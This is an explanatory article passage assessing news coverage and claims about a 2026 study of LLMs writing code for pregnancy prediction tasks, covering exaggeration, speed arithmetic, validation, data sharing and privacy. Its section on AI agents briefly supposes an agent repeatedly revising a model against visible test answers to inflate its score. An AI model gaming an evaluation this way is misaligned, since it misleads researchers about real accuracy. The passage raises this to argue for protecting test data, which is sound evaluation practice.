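Gadye also wrote that the LLMs had built their models "with no human input". The next paragraph of the release contradicts this by describing how carefully the researchers phrased the prompts. People had also chosen the outcomes to predict, cleaned the bacterial data and installed the software. Gadye presumably meant that nobody helped the LLMs write or repair the code, which is true and still impressive.

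SciTechDaily improved on the press release by changing the phrase to "without human coding support". TUN reported that nobody wrote or edited any of the code, which is slightly too strong because the researchers made a few minor edits, none of which fixed errors.

### The wrong definition of accuracy

Live Science defined accuracy in machine learning as the share of predictions that are correct. This is a real measure, but Sarwal and colleagues used RMSE for the age tasks and AUROC for the birth tasks. The share of correct predictions would mean little on the age tasks, because someone would have to decide whether an estimate of 30.2 weeks, for example, counts as correct for a placenta whose true age is 30.4 weeks.

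On the birth tasks, the definition would make useless models look good. Of the 148 pregnancies in the bacterial test set, 13 ended before 32 weeks. A model that predicted "no" for every woman would be right about the other 135, for an accuracy of 91%, but it would miss every early preterm birth. Its AUROC would be 0.5, the same as guessing, because it gives every woman the same risk. Live Science also calls the LLMs' code "very accurate". A reader who applies its definition will assume that the code got most of its predictions right, but the study contains no such result.

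The article has two smaller errors. Sullivan writes that the code predicted "a baby's gestational age at birth", but in the blood task it estimated how far along the pregnancy was when the woman gave the sample. He also appears to credit o3-mini with the win on the placental task, which 4o and DeepSeek-R1 achieved. The confusion is understandable because o3-mini-high had the highest total score.

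### The wrong Tarca

The European Animal Research Association (EARA) published a short summary on 23 February. It ends with a quotation about how researchers "with a limited background in data science" will no longer have to spend hours debugging code, which EARA attributes to Victor Tarca, the high school student. The speaker was Adi Tarca, the Wayne State professor who led two of the competitions. Both men are in the release, and Gadye gives only the surname after the quotation, so they are easy to confuse. The error makes a senior scientist's prediction about other people's work read as a beginner's account of his own experience.

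EARA also misdescribed the tasks. It reports that four chatbots could write code that "predicted birth dates as well as data scientists", but none of the four tasks was to predict a date of birth.

### How much exaggeration starts in press releases?

In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) at Cardiff University tested how often exaggerated health news follows an exaggerated press release. They compared 462 releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011 with the scientific papers behind them and the 668 news stories that followed.

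They counted a claim as exaggerated if it was stronger than the one in the paper. For example, if a paper reported that people under stress drink more wine, a release stating that wine causes stress would count. Among the releases relevant to each category, 40% contained exaggerated advice, 33% contained exaggerated causal claims, and 36% contained exaggerated conclusions about humans from research on animals or cells.

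News stories were much more likely to contain exaggerated claims if the press release did. For causal claims, 81% of stories contained exaggeration when the release did (odds of about 4.3 to 1), compared with 18% when it didn't (about 0.2 to 1). The odds were therefore about 20 times as high after an exaggerated release.

The Cardiff group later repeated the study with 348 press releases from 2014 and 2015, and this time two researchers coded every item independently (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2019, *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*). The table shows the percentage of news stories that exaggerated in each study.

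| Kind of exaggeration | 2011, exaggerated release | 2011, other releases | 2014–15, exaggerated release | 2014–15, other releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 58% | 17% | 49% | 60% |
| Causal claims | 81% | 18% | 82% | 16% |
| Conclusions about humans | 86% | 10% | 72% | 9% |

The results for causal claims and conclusions about humans held up well, but the link for advice disappeared. Bratton and colleagues suspect the problem was how they defined exaggerated advice. If a press officer responsibly added a warning not to eat too much chocolate to a release about its benefits, the coding rules would count the warning as exaggerated advice. They also cite a Dutch study of 129 university releases, in which other researchers found the same strong link between releases and news.

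These studies can't prove that press releases cause the exaggeration. Matt Shipman, a press officer at North Carolina State University, pointed out to National Geographic that a researcher prone to exaggerate could be the source. Sumner told the magazine that he didn't want to blame press officers and that academics probably don't engage with the process as much as they should.

SciTechDaily, TUN and Digital Journal reproduce the structure and much of the wording of the press release on the preterm birth study, so their vagueness about which task the AI won almost certainly came from the release. Some of the overstatement began earlier, in the abstract of the 2025 preprint, where Sarwal and colleagues claimed too much for the top LLM. An earlier study of clinical trials, cited by Sumner and colleagues, suggests that this is common, as it found only four cases in which news stories contained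 spin that was absent from the paper's abstract.

The outlets, not Gadye, introduced other errors: the description of the researchers as "stunned", the claim that the dataset covered the whole United States, and the definition of accuracy in Live Science.

The newest research on the subject is about a different field. In *Discordance in causal terminology between scientific papers and subsequent press releases*, Eagle and Sherry (2026) examined 61 press releases about chronic traumatic encephalopathy, a brain disease found in people who have had repeated blows to the head. They scored words like "associated" 0, words like "suggest" 1 and words like "cause" 2, then averaged the scores for each text. The release scored higher than the paper's abstract in 39 cases (63.9%). The average was 0.96 for releases and 0.74 for abstracts.

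The method is crude because it scores words without their context, so "does not cause" gets the same 2 points as "causes". The release with the largest gap also contained only one scored word. Eagle and Sherry didn't look at the news stories that followed, so their study supports only the first half of the Cardiff finding, that releases often make stronger claims than papers do.

UCSF's release gives no health advice and makes no causal claim about preterm birth, so none of these measures would have caught its main problem. It attaches a general statement about AI's success to a task on which AI did poorly. *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings* (2024) is more relevant. It compares findings in papers with the versions in science news and on Twitter, and most of the reported versions were more general than the originals. The headlines about the preterm birth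 study also generalized, turning a lower error on one set of placentas into a claim about "analyzing medical data".

In the same research, journalists reported 13% of the uncertain findings as certain and 15% of the certain ones as uncertain, which gives less support to the idea that they always make findings sound more certain. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) reports that journalists tended to tone down findings from abstracts and overstate those from limitations sections.

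Who gets quoted may also affect the tone of coverage. *Disappointment or hype?*, an analysis of AI coverage in three leading US newspapers, found a mostly cautious tone, which became more positive when only developers or vendors discussed their own tools. Sarwal and colleagues don't sell LLMs, but they had an interest in promoting their study. SciTechDaily, TUN, EARA and ScienceBlog quoted only the study's authors, and ZeroHedge and Digital Journal quoted nobody by name. Live Science, the only outlet that spoke to people outside the study, gave the most space to the risks.

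The evidence is mixed on whether universities get less coverage when they issue more careful press releases. Neither Cardiff study found that exaggerated releases got significantly more coverage. In the Dutch study, exaggerated releases were about 1.5 times as likely to make the news, though the margin of error ranged from almost no difference to double. Caveats don't seem to deter journalists. In the 2011 sample, 69% of the releases that qualified a causal claim made the news, compared with 51% of those that didn't, a gap just short of statistical significance.

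## Does faster analysis mean faster medical discovery?

Faster analysis probably speeds up discovery about preterm birth only a little. An AI system can write in minutes the code that a programmer would need hours or days to write, but coding is a small part of the time between a medical question and a test that doctors can use. Collecting data, checking predictions on new patients and finding out whether treatment helps the women at risk all take much longer. The headlines about faster discovery drew on three comparisons of speed, each measuring something different.

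### Three claims about speed

| Stage | AI-assisted study | Human comparison | Same on both sides | Different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the code | A few seconds to 2 minutes | A few hours to a few days, or 3 months | Basic task and test data | The human figures are an estimate and a deadline |
| Getting results | About 3 months | "Years" | Basic task and test data | The competition organisers also had to prepare the data and score the entries |
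| Whole project | 6 months, to submission | 3 months plus nearly 2 years, to publication | Basic task and test data | End point, amount of work and research question |

Sarwal and colleagues report that the successful LLMs usually returned their code within two minutes, and they compare this with the three months that teams had to enter a competition. Three months was the time allowed, and a team could have done its work in a single weekend. Gadye more realistically estimates that an experienced programmer would need between a few hours and a few days, though the researchers didn't time any programmers. The two-minute figure also excludes the time spent writing the prompt and the LLMs whose code never ran.

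On the placental task, the LLMs' programs took a few hours to run, while the top three human teams' models took dozens of hours to fit. The LLMs' programs were faster because they used a simple model, and a person who chose ridge regression would have saved time too.

The second claim comes from Live Science, which reported that the students had their results in about three months. The human teams had the same amount of time. At two minutes each, the study's 48 programs would have taken about an hour and a half to write, so nearly all of the three months must have gone to other work, such as designing the test, running the programs and scoring the output.

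The third claim compares six months with more than two years, but the six months end when Sarwal and colleagues submitted their paper, while the two years end when a journal published the competition's results. The researchers posted a preprint in July 2025 and published the paper in a journal seven months later. If they submitted it at about the time of the preprint, the project took about 13 months from start to publication.

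The timeline given for the human analysis looks too long. Gadye writes that compiling and publishing the results of the bacterial competition took nearly two years, but the competition closed in September 2022 and Golob and colleagues published their paper 15 months later, in December 2023. Adding the three months of the competition gives about 18 months, against about 13 for the AI study. The AI study was still about five months faster, but that difference is far smaller than the one between 27 months and six.

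### The arithmetic of a bottleneck

Even with Gadye's longer figure, faster coding can explain only a small part of the gap. If all three months of the competition were spent on coding and AI cut that time to zero, the project would take 24 months instead of 27, making it about 1.1 times as fast (27/24). With the 18-month figure, it would be 1.2 times as fast (18/15).

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. If coding takes up a share *p* of a project and becomes *s* times faster, then

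overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*)

With *p* at 3/27, making the coding ten times faster gives an overall speed-up of 1.11. Making it a thousand times faster raises that only to 1.12, and no improvement in coding speed can raise it above 1.125.

Going from 27 months to six saved 21 months. Coding can account for at most three of those, so the other 18 must have come from something else.

Most of the time saving came from work that the competitions' organisers had already done. The researchers started with clean tables, defined questions, held-back test sets and human scores, and they didn't have to recruit teams or score hundreds of entries.

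The study's design saved time as well. When a program crashed, the researchers recorded the crash as a result and moved on, whereas in an ordinary project someone would have had to fix the program before work could continue. Sirota also told Live Science that "we got lucky with the review process".

The two projects also had different aims. The competition's organisers were looking in bacteria for signs of preterm birth. The 2026 study measured how well LLMs write code, and reported no new marker or cause of preterm birth. The six months it took to test this software therefore can't show how long a medical discovery would take.

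The remaining 24 months could also shrink. AI can help organisers draft the paper and write the code that scores entries and analyses the winning models. Sirota told Live Science that generative AI could speed up data cleaning too. If AI eliminated the coding and halved the other 24 months, the project would take 12 months, making it 2.25 times as fast. But neither the 2026 study nor its press release includes a measurement of the time saved on those steps.

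### How much time does AI save programmers?

The best controlled measurements come from METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. They are about professional software development, not health research, but they cover whole tasks, including the time people spend checking and fixing what the AI wrote.

For the first experiment, in early 2025, Joel Becker and colleagues recruited 16 experienced developers, who brought 246 tasks from software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, the researchers decided at random whether the developer could use AI, so that the two sets of tasks would be similar in difficulty. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* quotes the researchers' description of the design.

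The developers took 19% longer with AI (margin of error 2% to 39% longer).

METR started a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, 10 of whom had taken part in the first. The returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI (with a margin of error from 38% less to 9% more), and the new recruits took an estimated 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both ranges include zero, so neither result rules out the possibility that AI made no difference.

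METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks the true saving is probably larger. Many developers refused to join the study because they didn't want to do half their tasks without AI. Among those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. The experiment was therefore missing many of the tasks on which AI saves the most time. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more people. And some developers ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long each task had taken.

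So newer tools probably save time instead of adding to it, but METR's data can't show how much. AI coding tools have improved again since then. The saving may also be larger for health researchers who write short, self-contained analyses than for developers who know a large program thoroughly. A student who can't code may gain the most, because the alternative is finding someone who can.

Cutting three months of coding by 18% would save about 16 days, which would make a 27-month project roughly 2% faster.

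### From a model to a patient

Before a model that predicts well on one set of data can help anyone, researchers have to test it on different patients and show that acting on its predictions benefits them. Regulators may also have to approve it, and hospitals have to start using it.

Most models that predict pregnancy outcomes are never externally validated, meaning tested on data from another place or a later period. *Machine learning to predict adverse perinatal outcomes* (Zhang, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 studies that used routine clinical data to predict preterm birth, stillbirth or unusually small babies. The studies contained 1,439 models, but only 11 of the 90 studies included external validation. Without it, nobody can tell whether a model has found patterns that apply to pregnancy generally or only to how one hospital works.

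The preterm birth models had a median AUROC of 0.73, well above the LLMs' 0.57 on bacteria, though the data are too different for a direct comparison. In the seven preterm birth studies that reported an AUROC for external validation, the median was 0.76, so the few models that researchers tested this way performed about as well as the models overall. However, Zhang and colleagues rated every study's evaluation at high risk of bias. Some models used information that doctors don't have until the baby is born, such as birth weight.

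Timing is another obstacle. In studies that included information from late pregnancy or the birth itself, the models that used it always performed best, but they also leave doctors the least time to act.

Checking a model on new patients can require a whole new study. In *Protocol for the external validation of machine learning models for risk prediction*, Domínguez-del Olmo, Melchor and colleagues (2026) plan to test models for early-onset preeclampsia at several hospitals. The study is prospective, which means that the researchers enrol women and then wait for the outcomes of their pregnancies, and faster code can't shorten that wait.

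Researchers can avoid the wait by using existing records, but those records still took years to accumulate. A preeclampsia model from Weill Cornell Medicine drew on 58,839 pregnancies at three New York hospitals between October 2020 and May 2025, according to AONL's *Study: Machine learning tool predicts preeclampsia risk*. Weill Cornell Medicine's *New Model May Predict Preeclampsia in Late Pregnancy* gives the publication date as 6 March 2026. The records span more than four and a half years, while the analysis, writing and peer review done after the last record took at most about ten months.

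A larger project shows that plenty of data and a test on outside patients may still not be enough. *Could AI be used to predict pregnancy complications?* (McCormick, 2026) describes how researchers at MIT and the health provider Kaiser Permanente Northern California trained models on more than 400,000 pregnancies over ten years. The aim was to predict seven problems, including preterm birth, from routine measurements and background information. The researchers then tested the models on a smaller set of patients from All of Us, a US National Institutes of Health research project.

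The team had first reviewed more than 800 earlier papers and concluded that existing models still fall short. Many needed specialised data or did badly on patients unlike those they were trained on. Cassandra Parent, the paper's first author, named gestational diabetes, preeclampsia and gestational hypertension (high blood pressure in pregnancy), but not preterm birth, as the conditions for which prediction could make a difference at a reasonable cost.

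Even an accurate warning of preterm birth is of limited use if doctors can do little in response. Sarwal and colleagues write that no effective treatment exists to prevent preterm birth, except progesterone for women with a short cervix. Other drugs can protect a baby who comes early, but researchers would still have to show that a new test helps doctors give those drugs to the right women at the right time.

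Showing that testing and treatment prevent preterm births takes a large trial. If 10% of women would normally give birth preterm and researchers hope to lower this to 8%, the standard formula gives about 3,200 women in each of two groups for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Researchers have to recruit all 6,400, treat those at risk and wait for every birth.

Regulatory approval can come without such a trial. In February 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2026) allowed the company Ultrasound AI to market Delivery Date AI, which estimates from ultrasound images when a woman will give birth. The FDA had received the application on 17 March 2025 and granted it 331 days later, although the law sets a target of 120 days. The agency required the company to compare the predicted dates with actual ones, but not to show that mothers or babies did better.

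The data behind this kind of software are much older than the application. *Perinatal artificial intelligence in ultrasound (PAIR) study*, an earlier test of the company's technology published in July 2025, used 877,141 images from 5,714 women who gave birth at the University of Kentucky between 2017 and 2021. For spontaneous preterm births, the newest version's predictions were still wrong by about 20 days on average.

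The FDA approved the software only for women who are 14 to 37 weeks pregnant with one baby and have no reliable due date. The label must carry a warning that the software is not intended to predict preterm birth or assess its risk. Yet according to Contemporary OB/GYN (2026), the company's founder, Robert Bunn, presented the decision as a milestone in reducing the burden of preterm birth. The approval is better evidence that AI can help date a pregnancy than that it can reduce preterm birth. Dating pregnancies was also the task on which the LLMs in the 2026 study did best.

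Adoption can take longer than any of this. Women traditionally have more and more antenatal appointments as pregnancy goes on. In 2011, doctors proposed assessing every woman's risks early instead, then watching the high-risk women more closely. Magee, Nicolaides and colleagues (2026) were still making the case for this 15 years later, in *The inverted pyramid of care in modern-day obstetrics*. Some of that time went into improving the idea, since researchers learned that some women need a second screening later in pregnancy.

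### The case for faster discovery

The bottleneck arithmetic treats research as a single project that moves through its stages in order. Optimists can fairly reply that faster analysis also lets researchers try more ideas, and so changes which ones they take forward to the slow stages.

Suppose one in ten promising predictors would pass a two-year validation study. A laboratory that chose among them at random would need to run ten studies, on average, to find one that works. If quick analyses of existing data let it discard the weakest ideas first, and raised the chance of success to one in five, it would need only five. Each study would still take two years, but the laboratory would get a working test with half the effort. In this way, AI could speed up discovery by much more than 1.1 times.

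Faster analysis can speed up discovery only if the analyses are informative, and so far building more models has not clearly led to better ones. Three quarters of the studies that Zhang and colleagues reviewed came out in 2022 or later. The newer studies had slightly higher AUROCs for preterm birth, but the difference could easily be due to chance, and their methods were no less prone to bias. Machine learning beat logistic regression, an older and simpler statistical method, by a median AUROC difference of just 0.01 on preterm birth. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the data are limiting performance, and they recommend looking for better predictors instead of building more models from the same records.

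Existing data can still yield useful findings. *Prognostic value of cervical length for spontaneous preterm birth in asymptomatic women* (2026) pooled the individual records of 91,404 women from 27 earlier studies. Doctors often treat a cervix shorter than 25 mm as a warning sign, but in the pooled data the risk started rising at lengths well above that. Compared with women whose cervix measured 40 mm, women had about twice the odds of a spontaneous preterm birth at 30 mm and about six times the odds at 20 mm.

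That project needed no new patients, but it still took nearly six years from the first search for studies in September 2020 to publication in June 2026. The researchers got data on only 51% of the eligible women. An LLM could write the statistical code for such a project, but it can't make other research groups share their records.

AI may also help researchers find what others have already learned. Sirota's team built Chat PTB, a tool that uses papers by the March of Dimes research network to answer questions and gives references. Live Science reports that it does a job in seconds that used to take hours.

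A more immediate use would be to run a quick AI analysis before starting a large project. Since the best LLM matched the typical team on the bacterial data, the organisers could have learned in an afternoon roughly what a typical entry would achieve. For early preterm birth, though, they might have wrongly concluded from the LLMs' near-chance result that the bacteria weren't worth studying further. The winning human team made good predictions using richer data from the same women.

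## What did the authors say AI could change in research on large health datasets?

The study's senior authors predicted that AI would speed up the programming in health research and let people with little training do more of it. In the paper, they also said it could make analyses easier to reproduce, but worried that researchers who all rely on similar LLMs may end up with the same few models. Their experiment is good evidence that some LLMs can write working code from a precise description of clean data. Most of their other predictions go beyond what they tested.

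### Building the pipeline

Sirota made the broadest claim, saying in Gadye's press release that building analysis pipelines is one of the biggest bottlenecks in data science and that AI tools could relieve it. An analysis pipeline is the chain of code that loads and prepares data, fits a model and scores it.

The best LLM wrote seven working pipelines out of eight, so the claim has some support. But the LLMs did worst on the blood task, which required the most work. Before fitting a model, the code had to download the data from a public archive and match each sample to its label. Only 3 of the 16 attempts worked, compared with 6 of 16 on each of the other three tasks. The evidence is therefore stronger that LLMs can fit a model to a tidy table than that they can produce the table.

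Sirota told Live Science that generative AI could also speed up "the cleaning part and normalization of data". Normalisation means adjusting measurements so that samples from different laboratories or machines can be compared. In the paper, Sarwal and colleagues similarly write that LLMs can automate complex preparation steps and so keep data handling consistent. They didn't test either idea, since their data were already clean.

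Cleaning data would be a harder test for AI than modelling because bad cleaning code often runs without an error and can even improve the model's score. Suppose two studies each followed 100 women, and 40 gave birth preterm in the first study, which recruited women at high risk, compared with 10 in the second. If the code fails to remove the differences between the two laboratories' measurements, a model can learn to recognise the laboratory and give every woman in the first study the higher risk score. On a test set with the same mix of women, that model would have an AUROC of 0.70 (counting ties as half), higher than the 0.68 scored by the best human team in the preterm birth competition. But it couldn't distinguish between women in the same study, and it would be useless at a third hospital.

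### Fewer collaborators, more shared data

Adi Tarca predicted in the release that researchers who know little data science "won't always need to form wide collaborations" or spend hours fixing code if they use generative AI. He said they could focus on answering the right biomedical questions.

The study was a fairly wide collaboration, with 12 authors from four research institutions and a high school. Specialists who had run the competitions designed the method, and two authors with programming expertise, one of whom had contributed software packages to R, reviewed the output. Nobody spent hours debugging because the experiment's rules didn't allow it. The code failed in 43 of 64 attempts, and in an ordinary project a person or an AI system would have had to fix it or start again.

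Sirota told Live Science that the effectiveness of the junior scientists "truly inspired and amazed me". That reaction is fair, given that a high school student is listed near the top of the author list in a good journal. But the researchers didn't compare the students with similar students who had no AI, or with students who had AI but no experienced supervisors, so nobody knows how much of the success was due to the LLMs. To test Tarca's prediction properly, researchers would give biologists a dataset and a question, have half work with an LLM and half with a statistician, and ask independent experts to check the analyses for errors.

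Tarca did say "won't always", and he is probably right in some cases. A biologist with a clean table and a standard question could well get a usable first model from an LLM, as happened with the placental data.

In the same release, Tomiko Oskotsky stressed that "this kind of work is only possible with open data sharing," which she described as pooling the experiences of many women and the expertise of many researchers. Tarca expects fewer collaborators while Oskotsky credits a great many, but they are mostly talking about different people. Tarca means the programmers and statisticians who analyse existing data. Those data exist because other researchers recruited pregnant women, took samples, followed them to the birth and made the results freely available, and an LLM replaces none of that work.

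Research on large health datasets has taken a lot of people. Oskotsky and Sirota run a shared database of preterm birth studies for the March of Dimes. *Enabling precision medicine in neonatology, an integrated repository for preterm birth research* (Sirota, Thomas and colleagues, 2018), which introduced the database, has 26 authors.

The two positions are still somewhat in tension. Research groups that share data often get something in return, such as a part in the analysis and their names on the paper. If outsiders can do the analysis without them, sharing may become less attractive. The outsiders would also lose the help of the people most likely to know that, say, one hospital recorded its dates differently. But making analysis easier also makes every shared dataset more useful, which gives funders a reason to pay directly for sharing.

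At least one funder with an interest in AI agrees with Oskotsky about the data. In *Public Data for Health*, Mahajan and Trefethen (2026) announced more than $125 million in grants from the OpenAI Foundation for open scientific datasets. They expect many of the remaining breakthroughs in disease to come from combining better models with more observations. They also argue that some valuable datasets may never exist without such funding, because no single institution has enough reason to pay for them. One of the grants will fund competitions on how drug molecules behave in the body, using hidden test data much like the DREAM challenges.

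US government policy may be moving the other way. In December 2025, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main public funder of medical research, drafted a policy that would make many kinds of human data controlled-access by default. Researchers would have to apply for the data, prove their identity and meet security standards. The list in NIH's (2025) draft includes personal health data, as well as gene-activity and DNA methylation data, the types used in the blood and placental tasks. Institutions could share these data openly only if participants had explicitly agreed and a review found the risk very low, or if a federal law or international agreement provided for it.

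The draft wouldn't require anyone to restrict access to data that are already public, so researchers could still repeat the 2026 study, but it would affect the next study of this kind. NIH took comments until 18 March 2026 and released them in April in *Compiled Public Comments on the Request for Information* (2026). In one response, FASEB (2026), a federation of American biology societies, warned that the longer list would especially burden institutions with less experience or money. Researchers at those institutions may have the most to gain from AI that writes code, but they would find it harder to get data to use it on.

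### Standard code and identical models

Sarwal and colleagues also argue that LLMs could make analyses more standardized and reproducible. In a large competition, every team writes code in its own way, and many explain it badly. Only 37 of the 87 teams in the blood competition described their methods well enough to be ranked. The LLMs' programs were short and usually had comments explaining each step. The researchers published all 48 programs with their output and error messages, so anyone can rerun them.

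That does make the results easier to check, but mainly because the code is public, and human teams can publish their code too.

In the repeat runs with o3-mini-high, the same prompt didn't always produce the same code. The researchers had left temperature, the setting that controls how much chance goes into an LLM's answers, at its default. Companies also update and withdraw their LLMs, so a prompt that worked in 2025 may later give a different result or none at all. Researchers who want others to be able to repeat an analysis therefore need to keep the code itself. NIH (2026) advises researchers to describe clearly how they used AI in data analysis, with enough detail about the methods for others to reproduce the work.

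The authors also suggest that LLMs could help researchers avoid overstating how accurate their models are, because the working code had no data leakage. But they had no rate of leakage by people to compare this with, since the competition teams never had the test answers and so couldn't have leaked them. The result therefore doesn't show that LLMs avoid this error more often than people do.

Sarwal and colleagues acknowledge a drawback of standard code, warning that LLMs "may converge on a narrow set of model architectures or analytic approaches". This had already happened in their own experiment. Code from 4o and DeepSeek-R1 gave identical predictions for every sample on both age tasks, as did code from the three best-scoring models on both bacterial tasks. Such exact matches almost certainly require the same method with the same settings. LLMs from different companies probably learned the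 same approaches from many of the same public examples.

This agreement is convenient for someone checking a colleague's work, but it's a serious problem for a competition, because the organisers learn by comparing different approaches. On the blood task, three LLMs had the same error of 5.4 weeks, while the best human team got 4.5 weeks from the competition's data. If all 87 teams had submitted an LLM's answer, the organisers would have seen many entries tied at 5.4 weeks and might have concluded that more accurate predictions from gene activity in blood weren't possible.

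Variety can also directly improve accuracy, because averaging the predictions of different models can cancel out some of their errors. For a blood sample taken in week 20 of a pregnancy, one model might estimate 23 weeks and another 18. Their average, 20.5, is closer than either estimate. If the second model were a copy of the first, the average would be 23, and adding more copies would not change it.

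With ten models, the benefit depends on how similar their errors are. Suppose each model has a typical error of *s*, and their errors average out to zero over many samples. Let *r* be the correlation between any two models' errors, which is 1 if they always make the same mistakes and 0 if their mistakes are unrelated. The typical error of the average of *n* models is then

*s* × √(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*)

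For ten models that are each typically wrong by 5 weeks, this gives:

| Correlation between the models' errors | Typical error of the average (weeks) |
|---|---|
| 1 (identical models) | 5.0 |
| 0.8 | 4.5 |
| 0.5 | 3.7 |
| 0 (unrelated errors) | 1.6 |

The last row is out of reach in practice because models that learn from the same women tend to make similar mistakes. If they all overestimate early pregnancies, as the winning blood model did, averaging can't remove the shared part of the error. Averaging models that have found no signal doesn't help either. Realistic gains are closer to those in the bacterial competition, where combining the strongest teams' predictions raised the AUROC for preterm birth from 0.69 to 0.74. That was a bigger improvement than most teams managed on their own, and it required models that differed from one another.

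Convergence may be fairly easy to reduce. The researchers gave every LLM the same instructions and let it choose the method, and the repeat runs suggest that even a single LLM will vary its approach. A competition organiser could ask for ten programs, each using a different named method. That would restore some variety, but only among methods someone thought to name. The winning bacterial entry for preterm birth gave more weight to samples taken later in pregnancy, an idea about the data that wouldn't appear on a list of standard methods.

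### Cost and privacy

All 21 successful attempts came from the large LLMs, which the researchers used over the internet, and none from the small ones they ran on their own computer. Sarwal and colleagues conclude that cloud LLMs are more reliable, while local ones give researchers more control and privacy. They name cost, data security and privacy as the main challenges. They give no prices, but generating a page of code is cheap, so cost matters more for systems that call an LLM hundreds of times.

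The small LLMs probably failed because of their size rather than where they ran, so a hospital may not have to choose between code that works and data that stay private. DeepSeek-R1, one of the four LLMs that succeeded, is free to download, and an institution with powerful enough computers can run the full version on site. The researchers' own machine, with 192 GB of memory, was too small to run it in its standard form.

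The cloud LLMs in the study did not need access to patient data. The researchers sent each LLM a description of the data, received code and ran it on their own system. For example, a researcher might tell an LLM that a table has 300 rows, one for each woman, that the column "preterm" contains a 1 or a 0, and that the other 5,000 columns are measurements. The LLM can write a full analysis from that description. The company that runs it learns the names of some columns but nothing about any of the women. If the researcher pastes the table itself into the chat, the company receives all 300 records.

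The study's data were public, so privacy wasn't a concern, but the same procedure would work for confidential records if researchers were careful. Researchers often paste in a few rows to show an LLM the format, or copy an error message that happens to contain a patient's value. It is safer to make up a small table with the same columns and false numbers, and to use that for all the testing.

NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025) bars researchers from entering controlled-access genetic data into public generative AI tools, through prompts or otherwise. This is because they have agreed not to share the data with anyone who isn't named in their application, and the company behind a chatbot isn't named there. The procedure in the 2026 study should be compatible with the ban, since it used a description that contained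 nobody's data.

The same notice covers training generative AI on controlled-access data. A trained model can memorise parts of its training data and reveal them later, so NIH treats the model as a product of the data. Researchers may build one with NIH's approval, but they may share it only with collaborators who also have approval, and they may not keep it when the project closes. They can ask to renew a project that is about to expire. The notice is about generative models and doesn't mention ordinary prediction models, such as the ridge regression that performed well on the placenta data.

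NIH described these limits as a stopgap until it issues fuller guidance. In its May 2025 *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools*, it asked researchers how to prevent leaks without discouraging innovation. On its *Artificial Intelligence* page, it also warns more generally that any research data sent to an outside AI provider could be disclosed unintentionally.

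Some of the uses that Sarwal and colleagues look forward to require giving the AI patient data, not just a description of the data. They point to NYUTron, a language model trained on the text of health records, and RETFound, which was trained on images of the retina. These models make the predictions themselves, so they need the doctor's notes or the scan as input. A hospital can run such a model inside its own secure network, but this takes computers and staff that a small research group is unlikely to have.

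### AI agents and ChatPTB

As a next step, Sarwal and colleagues propose testing AI agents, which can run and revise their own code. An agent could probably have fixed many of the failures in the 2026 study, such as a call to a software package that doesn't exist.

Agents make patient privacy harder to protect, as the authors acknowledge when they call for careful thought about secure data access. Programmers commonly print the first few rows of a table to check that it loaded properly. When an agent does this, the rows usually go back to the LLM as input for its next step. If the LLM runs on an outside company's computers, patient data leave the institution even though no one pasted them into a prompt.

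Scoring agents fairly will also take more care. In the 2026 study, letting the programs load the test answers did little harm because no LLM got a second try. An agent that could see its test score might revise its model 50 times and keep the version that happened to do best on the women in the test set. Researchers would have to keep the test answers out of the agent's reach, as the DREAM organisers did with human teams.

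Before the 2026 paper, Sirota and Oskotsky's team built a literature assistant called ChatPTB. According to March of Dimes (2025), the team developed it with Peraton, a technology company, and a test version came out in the summer of 2025. Users can ask, for example, what the risk factors for preterm birth are or which vaginal bacteria are most beneficial, and ChatPTB lists the papers its answer is based on.

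ChatPTB draws only on papers that the March of Dimes funded. It probably finds relevant passages in those papers and has ChatGPT write an answer from them. The charity describes it as "trained only" on those papers, but ChatGPT learned from a vast range of other text. Working from these passages should reduce invented claims, and the references let users check the answers. But ChatPTB can miss important findings from research that others funded, which matters for a question as broad as what causes preterm birth.

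Sirota said she hoped ChatPTB would be more accurate than ChatGPT, but March of Dimes gives no test results. A straightforward test would be to give both systems the same few hundred questions and have specialists mark the answers without knowing which system wrote them.

Oskotsky wants ChatPTB to give scientists outside the field clear and accurate information from the start, which she expects to "dramatically increase the chances of an enduring research partnership".

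## Do other tests of AI on biomedical data agree?

The LLMs in the 2026 study dated from early 2025 or earlier, and Sarwal and colleagues scored each on a single try. As of December 2026, much stronger models work as agents that correct their own code. *BixBench3* (Koch, Wassie and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI went from completing tasks that take people minutes in 2024 to completing tasks that take people 16 hours or more in 2026.

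Other tests that measured the same thing as the 2026 study mostly agree with it that LLMs do about as well as a typical human analyst on clean tables of data. Scores on harder work vary widely. The best system now answers more than 80% of the questions in one set of short bioinformatics problems, but agents that try to reproduce whole studies from raw data get only about half of the results right.

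### Which failures can an agent repair?

An agent could probably have fixed most of the crashes in the 2026 study. If a program tries to load a package that doesn't exist, it stops with an error that includes the package's name, and the agent can pick a real one. If the code asks for a column that isn't in the table, the agent can print the column names and correct the line. It can also correct the wrong settings in a plotting function. A failed download is harder to fix because the cause may be outside the code, but an agent with internet access can read the archive's instructions and try another way to get the data.

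An agent gets no error message when working code answers the wrong question. Suppose a doctor wants to warn women at week 20 of pregnancy, and the data include swabs from week 35. A program that uses all the swabs will run and may score well, but the score doesn't measure how well it would work at week 20. Hidden flaws in the data, such as a clinic recording some births under the wrong week, also produce no error message. An agent might find such a flaw if it looked, but it can finish the analysis without looking.

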